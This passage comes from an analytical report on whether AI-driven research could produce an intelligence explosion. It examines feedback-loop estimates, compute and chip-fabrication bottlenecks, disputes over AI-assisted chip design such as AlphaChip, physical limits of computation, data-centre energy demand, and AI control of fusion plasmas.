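Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. The input ranges reflect what researchers have published rather than well-tested probabilities, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the draws. Of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, 85 per cent led to an explosion, compared with none of the slowest fifth.

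Much lower thresholds usually depend on leaving out weak links. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth, assuming that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. According to the column, such bottlenecks are important, but automating new tasks quickly enough can offset them.

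### Whether fixed compute blocks the loop

In Tadepalli's model, compute includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips those researchers need for experiments, such as training a system to test a new method. This is a major omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training.

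If chips are scarce, better-designed experiments could make up for some of the shortage, but how much is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

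They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Counting all research compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that abundant labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that experiments must be as large as the most advanced training runs, they got −0.10. A negative value makes little sense here, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

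The optimistic version holds only if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large training runs. The last row of Tadepalli's efficiency estimates gives some reason to doubt that they do. The study behind it accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in language-model efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that did not depend on scale. The rest came from methods whose benefits would stop growing if training runs stopped growing. Developers could still look for new methods suited to runs of the present size, but nobody knows how many they would find.

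Fixed compute would therefore probably weaken the loop, but the evidence doesn't show that the loop would stop. In practice, the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop through chip production.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is one of the clearest examples of AI improving its own training. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, then tests each version and builds on the best. EA Crux Project's *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement*, a secondary source, lists a 23 per cent speed-up in the kernels used to train Gemini. Kernels are small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

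These are the company's own figures, and the overall gains were small. DeepMind said the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. For a company whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, recovering 0.7 per cent of that compute adds about as much as two days of growth.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why gains like these might produce only a "growth spurt". A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. As AI improves the parts of training that a computer can easily check, the parts AI can't improve make up a larger share of the remaining cost.

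Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI system, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

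Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26 per cent of the work, because by Amdahl's law, even if that work had taken no time, this alone would have made the whole about 1.35 times as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The pace may have changed in the autumn, or METR may have measured it differently.

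The index also gives a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If the work Claude doesn't lead counts as work that only people can do, its share fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in six months. Under Tadepalli's formula, that rate implies capability returns of about 0.8, which is below the threshold. This may understate what AI can do, because Claude may be capable of tasks that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead. Still, it suggests that capability returns may be less securely above the threshold than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

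Other company figures also show AI activity increasing much more than overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the constraint inside the company is now how much code people can review.

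Estimates of productivity gains are lower, and they rely on workers' own judgements. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four times. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI systems are far better now, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

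### A first estimate of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine figures like these into a single test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI systems on one scale based on their scores in many tests. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

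Progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute only if the product of these quantities exceeds 1. The first is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third comes from Epoch AI's work on compute and capability, which implies that tripling efficiency raises a system's score by about 7 points.

To sustain the acceleration, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, so the product is about 0.6. The loop speeds up progress but isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

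Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 per cent figure has been rising, and don't rule out passing the threshold soon. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress its most uncertain part. The true threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent, because if total research effort has grown faster than they assume, the same algorithmic progress implies a lower return on that effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

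Passing the threshold might still do little for the other fields needed to reach technological maturity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Much of AI's recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A feedback loop based on such problems might produce AI that is much better at programming but no better at designing drug trials.

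### Tests by people outside the companies

There is less independent evidence, and most of it covers only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. These are large improvements, but reproducing a result is easier than deciding what is worth researching.

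Tests of original research are less encouraging. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research more highly than people's ideas. When researchers carried out the ideas in the team's follow-up study, the AI ideas lost that advantage. Cunningham and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in how AI systems chose research and how they carried it out. An AI-written paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review in 2025, but for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference.

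Companies' own tests show a similar divide. Leading models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but do poorly at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues would expect this pattern if growth came in spurts, with AI rapidly improving some parts of the work until the remaining parts held back further progress.

### What to measure

No single measurement could prove that an intelligence explosion will happen. Ord points out that whether growth becomes explosive depends on the entire future course of the feedback loop, and today's returns, whether strong or weak, could change later. Noisy data adds to the uncertainty, because near the threshold a small difference in returns can separate acceleration from slowdown.

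Some popular measures could also mislead. An AI system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Ord would rather have companies report how long each generation takes, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

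Tadepalli estimates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. Companies could provide much of the data needed by publishing how much compute they need, year by year, to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues also want them to report how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

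A controlled experiment would be even more informative. A company could give similar research teams the same number of chips, assign some an older AI system and others a newer one, and have outsiders measure how much each team's algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. It could also vary the number of chips, which would help settle the dispute over experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial that varies labour and experimental compute, but warn that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour.

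The company would have to repeat the experiment over several generations of AI. If each threefold gain in efficiency at least tripled the teams' effective research effort, with the same chips and staff, that would be strong evidence that the research was speeding itself up. If effective effort kept growing by much less than that, and the time each generation took stopped shrinking, further acceleration would have to come from more chips or more people.

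## How far and how fast AI could improve chips

Better chips would let the same buildings and power supply run more AI researchers, which could keep research accelerating after progress in algorithms had slowed. How much chips could contribute depends on how close today's chips are to physical limits and how long each new generation takes to design and manufacture.

### The energy cost of a computation

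In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = k T ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia advertises up to 50 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. If the chip draws about 2 kilowatts, each operation uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly 14 million times Landauer's limit for a single bit.

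The real gap is much smaller, because one operation erases many bits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains many simple gates that each turn two bits into one, and the lost information becomes heat. Nobody knows how few bits a practical chip could erase per operation. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) considers a 15-core Intel processor with 4.3 billion transistors. If every transistor discards a bit in each clock cycle, the processor uses only about a thousand times the minimum energy. If each core discards just one 64-bit number per cycle, the gap is several million times larger.

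*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient conventional chips could become. It assumes that 30 to 3,000 transistors switch in each 4-bit operation. The low figure comes from a bare multiplying circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and the high figure allows for control circuits. Each switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, partly so that random heat doesn't flip the bit. Charging the wires between transistors often takes more energy than the transistors themselves. Designers can't simply space the wires further apart to reduce this energy, because signals would have further to travel, and light covers only 16 centimetres in one cycle of a modern AI chip.

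Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The Rubin figures imply a gap of about 190-fold. Comparing the two gaps understates progress since the H100, because Ho and colleagues converted between 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic by assuming that 4-bit operations need only a sixteenth of the energy, and real chips save less than that.

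Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. AI could shorten that time, but gains beyond 207-fold would require a different kind of chip.

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip had been free but used the same amount of power, computing would have been only about 11 times cheaper.

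Reversible computing might avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, and its circuits recover most of their electrical energy instead of turning it into heat. Known physics sets no minimum on the energy this takes. But such circuits save energy by switching slowly, and engineers would have to redesign chips around them. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their analysis for this reason.

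### What a planet-sized computer could do

Writers on the future often use much larger numbers, many of them from Bostrom's 2003 paper on the simulation argument. His figures for a human brain start at 10¹⁴ operations a second, based on scaling up a well-understood part of the retina. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives up to 10¹⁷.

| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
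| One Rubin chip, using 4-bit numbers | Up to 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube | 10²¹ |
| Computer with the mass of a large planet | 10⁴² |
| Upper bound for a one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

A single chip's speed is therefore already within Bostrom's range for a brain, though this counts 4-bit operations, which are very simple. The main obstacle to whole brain emulation is working out what to compute.

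The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the bound for a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change from one state to another, and the limit is higher for things with more energy. Lloyd assumed that all the computer's mass was available as energy, which would make it hundreds of millions of degrees hot. Bostrom relies instead on the much more cautious estimate for the planet-sized computer.

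He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The planet-sized machine, at 10⁴² operations per second, could do this in at most a millionth of a second. His range seems slightly low, though the difference hardly matters to his argument. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of life. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, simulating it would take about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, or at most 15 millionths of a second of the machine's time.

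The result depends on several assumptions:

- a simulation doesn't need to model the brain in much more detail than individual synapses;
- the surroundings cost little, because the computer can leave out anything nobody is looking at, such as the inside of the Earth;
- someone can build, power and cool the machine.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the simulated people would be conscious, but the calculation doesn't depend on this. The calculation measures the amount of work, not how long the simulation would take. Each moment of a life depends on the one before, and light takes almost half a second to cross a planet the size of Jupiter, so the machine would have to spread the work over a much longer period, using a tiny share of its capacity.

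The assumption about cooling is the hardest to meet. At Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips, 10⁴² operations a second would use about 2 × 10²⁶ watts, more than half the Sun's output. To radiate that much heat, a planet the size of Jupiter would have to be hotter than the surface of the Sun. The planet-sized computer therefore needs reversible circuits or something equally unlike today's chips. But Bostrom's conclusion has a large margin for error, because even a machine ten thousand times slower could do all the work in a fraction of a second running at full capacity.

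### From a design to a working chip

AI is most useful early in a chip's development, when the work is done on computers. Engineers first write code that describes what the circuits should do. They run simulations to check the code for mistakes, then use software to lay out the components and wires. At "tape-out" they send the finished layout to a factory.

The factory makes a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer. In lithography, a machine shines light through or off the masks to print the patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. Etching and adding materials, layer by layer, takes hundreds more steps.

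| Stage | Typical time | What AI does there now |
|---|---|---|
| Design and layout | Several months to two years | Writes code, places components and runs design software |
| Verification | Months, overlapping with design | Writes tests, runs simulations and traces mistakes |
| Making masks | Weeks | Helps calculate the patterns |
| Fabrication | Three to five months | Helps find defects and adjust machines |
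| Packaging, testing and installation | Months | Helps analyse test results |
| Building a new plant | Three to four years | Little that shortens construction |
| Developing a new kind of lithography | Up to two decades | Helps with simulations and the analysis of experiments |

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a leading-edge chip design to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending. A mistake found after tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars to fix, because the factory has to make new masks and start again.

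### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to speed up chip design with AI. It does floorplanning, deciding where to put the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Badly placed blocks need longer wires, which make the chip slower and less efficient.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues treated floorplanning, the arrangement of blocks on a chip, as a game. Their system places one block at a time and receives a score for the finished layout, based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Practising on other chips makes it better at placing the blocks of a new one. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

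According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the company has used AlphaChip in three generations of its own AI chips, and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek has adapted it. The number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 in the first generation to 15 in the second and 25 in the third.

The most detailed published criticism is *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov. He objected that the *Nature* results covered only five blocks of Google's private designs. The six-hour figure also left out the time the system spent practising on 20 other blocks. He cited two separate evaluations in which the system did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes many small random changes to a layout and becomes less likely to accept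 bad ones as it goes on.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that one of these evaluations had not tested their method properly. Its researchers gave the system no practice on other chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training early and tested it on older kinds of chip. The other evaluation was unpublished, and Markov had not disclosed that he was a co-author. They also reported that in a blind test on 20 blocks at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Software licences prevented them from publishing the details. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and in 2024 published an addendum that upheld the original work.

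Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests that Goldie and colleagues had criticised. Their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised, used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, along with more computers, longer training and more modern chip technology. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine comparisons, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in six. Human experts usually beat AlphaChip on the larger designs.

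| Method | Total length of wire | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 metres | About 21,500 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 metres | About 900 processor-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 metres | Under 12 hours of work |
| Commercial software | 23.1 metres | Under 3 processor-hours |

These tests answer most of the objections in Google's reply and are the best public evidence. They suggest that AlphaChip offers no clear advantage over older methods on public designs. It may still do better on Google's own chips after training on similar ones. Google's repeated use of it is some evidence that it does, but outsiders can't check this without the private designs.

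Even if all of Google's claims are right, faster floorplanning can't shorten the whole cycle much. Saving four weeks on a two-year project makes it about 4 per cent shorter.

### Agents that design whole chips

More recent systems try to do many stages of chip design. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) distinguishes AI, such as AlphaChip, that improves the answer to a single design problem from agents that decide which design programs to run and what to do with the results.

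Agents quickly became more independent. In the case study *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (December 2025), an agent designed several simple processors but needed a person's help to find the mistakes. Three months later, Krishna and colleagues reported that their company's agent had taken a processor from a 219-word description to a finished layout in 12 hours without help. The agent compared its processor with a trusted simulator, one instruction at a time. When the results differed, it traced the mistake to instructions that the processor should have skipped after a jump in the program, and fixed the design.

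The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, slightly below the target of 1.6, and is about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. No factory has made it, and none could without changes, because the agent used an academic model of a manufacturing process. Excluding its memory, the processor would occupy about 0.003 square millimetres, while an H100 covers 814. The project is good evidence that an agent can carry a small design through every stage, but weak evidence about large chips, whose parts can interact in far more ways. *CHIA* (2026), a research framework for designing hardware and software together, cites a later report from the same company on an AI accelerator that an agent built in 80 hours.

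People still have important roles in the more ambitious projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents redesigned a simple processor and tested each version on a reprogrammable chip, which avoids waiting for a factory to make it. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

The companies that sell chip-design software report large gains from AI. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that all the figures came from these companies or their customers. Cadence says its agent cut one round of verification from five weeks to less than a day, a more than 40-fold speed-up. Its competitor Synopsys claims a twofold speed-up, or up to fivefold in selected cases, for the whole process of turning a specification into verified code, which takes a team four to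 six months. Fujitsu reports productivity gains of only 10 to 30 per cent when writing code.

Amdahl's law predicts smaller gains over the whole process. Layout is also harder to speed up than verification. A single run of the layout software can take days or weeks, so even an agent that decides instantly what to try next has to wait for the result.

AI tools for chip design are changing quickly. Synopsys plans to make its newest agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Two days after announcing the agents, Synopsys agreed to develop a specialised model with OpenAI, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

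OpenAI says its models sped up parts of the work on its first chip, Jalapeño, a large commercial chip developed with Broadcom. It says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring, with design work beginning in mid-2024. The figures may be compatible because they start at different points. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI, so outsiders can't tell how much time it saved.

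The longer count puts tape-out in late 2025. The companies planned to start using the chip in late 2026, which would leave about a year for manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI made the 16 months of design ten times faster, the whole project would take just under 14 months instead of about 28, making it roughly twice as fast.

### Factories, lithography machines and memory

Even if companies design chips faster, they still need factories to produce more of them, and the factories need equipment that few suppliers can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024.

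The most advanced chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. It delivered 44 in 2024. ASML began developing the technology in the 1990s, but chipmakers didn't use it for large-scale production until about 2019. Engineers had to invent the light source, mirrors and materials and make them work together, which took many rounds of physical tests. AI could help choose the tests, but developing a replacement would probably still take many years.

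AI already helps with the calculations for the masks used to print chips. Light blurs the tiny patterns on a chip, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to print the right ones. Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could cut the calculation for one mask from two weeks to one night. Most of that gain came from running the work on faster chips, and Nvidia later said an AI method had roughly doubled the speed again. A factory would still need months to process the wafers.

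Memory is another limit. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. Micron started building a new memory plant in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first wafers in 2027.

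Memory also limits how much a faster processor can achieve. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes 0.15. Reading a 16-bit number therefore uses more energy than 500 operations. Designers can save energy by reusing each number many times or keeping the memory closer to the processor, but a processor ten times better would often be much less than ten times as useful if the memory stayed the same.

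AI companies can ease some of these shortages with better algorithms or by paying suppliers to expand. But they can't quickly solve a memory shortage if a new plant will take three years. Electricity for the data centres is a separate limit.

### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what might happen if AI researchers did all the work of improving the chips they ran on. In Ord's version, computing speed first doubles in two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

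The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that chip speed can still become infinite by a fixed date without doubling each generation. This happens if the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on.

Both calculations assume that a new generation of chips can arrive almost instantly. If each doubling takes at least six months, the first four finish after 2, 3, 3½ and 4 years, making computing 16 times as fast. The table also shows how long eight doublings would take, which would slightly exceed the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips if power use stays the same.

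| Shortest possible doubling time | Gain after four years | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Just under 4 years |
| Six months | 16-fold | 6 years |
| One year | 8-fold | 9 years |
| Two years | 4-fold | 16 years |

A minimum of six months is optimistic, since fabrication alone takes three to five months and Jalapeño seems to need about a year after tape-out. A minimum of one or two years fits today's factories better. As Ord notes, Solomonoff's example also ignores the rising cost and difficulty of improving chips, so the real gains would probably be even slower. Even so, doubling every year would achieve in nine years the gains that would take about two decades at the recent rate.

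### Signs of a shorter cycle

A rise in the number of new designs wouldn't show that AI had shortened the cycle. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, even though each generation takes years, because several teams work on different generations at the same time.

A better measure is the time from the start of design to the first thousand chips working in a data centre, for successive chips of similar complexity from the same company. OpenAI's next chip would be a useful comparison if the company published the dates, the size of the team and how much of the work AI did. An experienced team would probably be faster the second time anyway, so the evidence would be stronger if several companies reported similar gains.

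If AI improves verification, more chips should also work at the first attempt. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, only about 14 per cent of projects needed no further manufacturing run to fix mistakes. Each avoided run would save months. A rise in this share would be harder to explain away than shorter reported design times, which could reflect companies measuring from a different starting point.

Shorter design times would leave fabrication and construction as the main delays. The clearest sign that AI was shortening those delays too would be a new plant reaching full production in one year instead of three or four, or a lithography machine going from first prototype to large-scale use in a few years.

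## Whether energy supply can keep up

Even if AI shortened every stage of chipmaking, the finished chips would still need electricity, and so would the laboratories, factories and robots of a fast-growing economy. AI might also help to ease this limit by contributing to energy research.

### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics for governments, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, equivalent to a steady 55 gigawatts, and will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours.

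These totals are small compared with world electricity use. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) gives IEA figures of 28,600 terawatt-hours for world use in 2025 and 3.6 per cent growth in 2026. Data centres therefore used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the growth in world use in 2026 alone is about twice what the IEA expects data centres to add in five years. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre demand rose by 17 per cent that year, against 3 per cent for all electricity. The IEA also found that five regional clusters hold nearly half of American data-centre capacity, so local grids can run short even when world supply is ample.

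Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is third at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80 per cent of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

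The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At that pace, the power capacity of the largest operating site would double roughly every 16 months, and its computing capacity would double about every 11 months if chips kept getting more efficient at the recent rate. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so present plans imply a slowdown unless developers announce bigger sites.

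New supply is slow to arrive. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for grid connections, though developers will never build some of these. Solar and wind farms take one to five years to complete, while transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) also lists gas turbines and transformers among the bottlenecks.

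Some American developers plan to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. Kauf puts these projects at 47 gigawatts, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Gas turbines are also in short supply, after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

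These delays would slow but not stop the growth of AI research effort. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If the energy efficiency of chips also keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the compute those centres supply would rise about 11-fold over the same period, or 60 per cent a year. At that rate, AI research effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario would rise about a million-fold in a decade instead of ten million-fold. Their equation would still give more than a century of progress.

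The projection is uncertain. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

### A controller trained in a simulator

Nuclear fusion is the clearest example of AI use in energy research, because AI has both helped design the experimental machines and operated them. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Most planned power plants would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, an electrically charged gas. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from its walls.

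Physicists usually stretch the plasma vertically, because a tall cross-section allows higher pressure and better confinement. But a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts slightly upwards, the field that stretches it pulls it further up, and the control system has to correct the drift within a few milliseconds, or less than one in some machines. The system cannot measure the plasma's shape directly, so it estimates the shape from magnetic sensors around the vessel.

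Engineers normally handle this with several control loops, which they design and tune for each new shape. In 2022 a team from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in *Nature* that a single neural network had controlled the centre's tokamak, TCV. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results:

1. The researchers chose a target shape, position and electric current for the plasma, and wrote a formula that scored how close the plasma came.
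2. A physics simulator calculated how the plasma would respond to each set of coil voltages.
3. One network, the "actor", chose the voltages. A larger one, the "critic", learned to predict the future score, and its predictions guided changes to the actor.
4. The researchers varied properties of the plasma that they were unsure of, such as its electrical resistance, and penalised the actor for entering conditions where they did not trust the simulator.
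5. They ran the finished actor on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed over.

The actor read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It was fast enough because the critic ran only in the simulator. The actor held the plasma in several shapes, including one planned for the international reactor ITER, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

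This is good evidence that a controller can move from a simulator to a real tokamak when the simulator covers the relevant physics, but weaker evidence of progress towards a power plant. TCV's plasmas last about two seconds and produce no useful fusion power. Conventional controllers had already produced most of the single-plasma shapes, so the new controller mainly saved engineers' time.

Later work addressed problems that are harder to simulate. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. In 2025 a team led by Allen Wang at MIT studied shutdowns, during which a plasma can become unstable and dump its energy into the wall. They combined simple physical equations with a neural network and trained the model on 311 TCV pulses, only five of them in the high-performance conditions a power plant would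 need. Shutdowns planned with the model left less current and energy in the plasma at the end. One plan also worked at a current 20 per cent above the baseline, a small extrapolation.

AI has also replaced some slow calculations. In 2025 researchers from Commonwealth Fusion Systems and two American national laboratories trained a network to find which parts of a tokamak's wall lie in the magnetic "shadow" of others and so escape the worst heat. The network takes milliseconds, while the original program took about half an hour. Commonwealth is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston, which it hopes will release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. In October 2025 it agreed with DeepMind to use a fast simulator to search for good ways of running SPARC, and in January 2026 it announced a detailed digital model of the machine with Nvidia and Siemens. Both projects are meant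 to help prepare SPARC for operation, which the company then planned to start in 2027.

### What better control leaves undone

Even with perfect control of the plasma, fusion would still be a long way from a working power plant. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off about 80 per cent of the energy. Magnets can't hold neutrons, so they strike the reactor wall, knock its atoms out of place and make it brittle. AI can suggest alloys, but researchers still have to test them under irradiation, and no existing facility can produce enough neutrons of the right energy to imitate years inside a power plant. Spain and its partners are building one near Granada.

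Tritium supply is another problem for fusion. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is only about 25 to 30 kilograms, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Plants would therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, and nobody has yet run a complete system that does this. How much more tritium plants made than they burned would also limit how fast fusion could spread. If a plant of this size made 5 per cent more than it burned, and a new plant needed 5 kilograms to start, each plant would take almost two years to produce enough to start another.

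Construction takes even longer. Workers began building ITER in southern France in 2010, and in 2024 its managers postponed deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. Smaller machines with stronger magnets may be much quicker to build, as SPARC should help to show.

### Solar cells, batteries and grids

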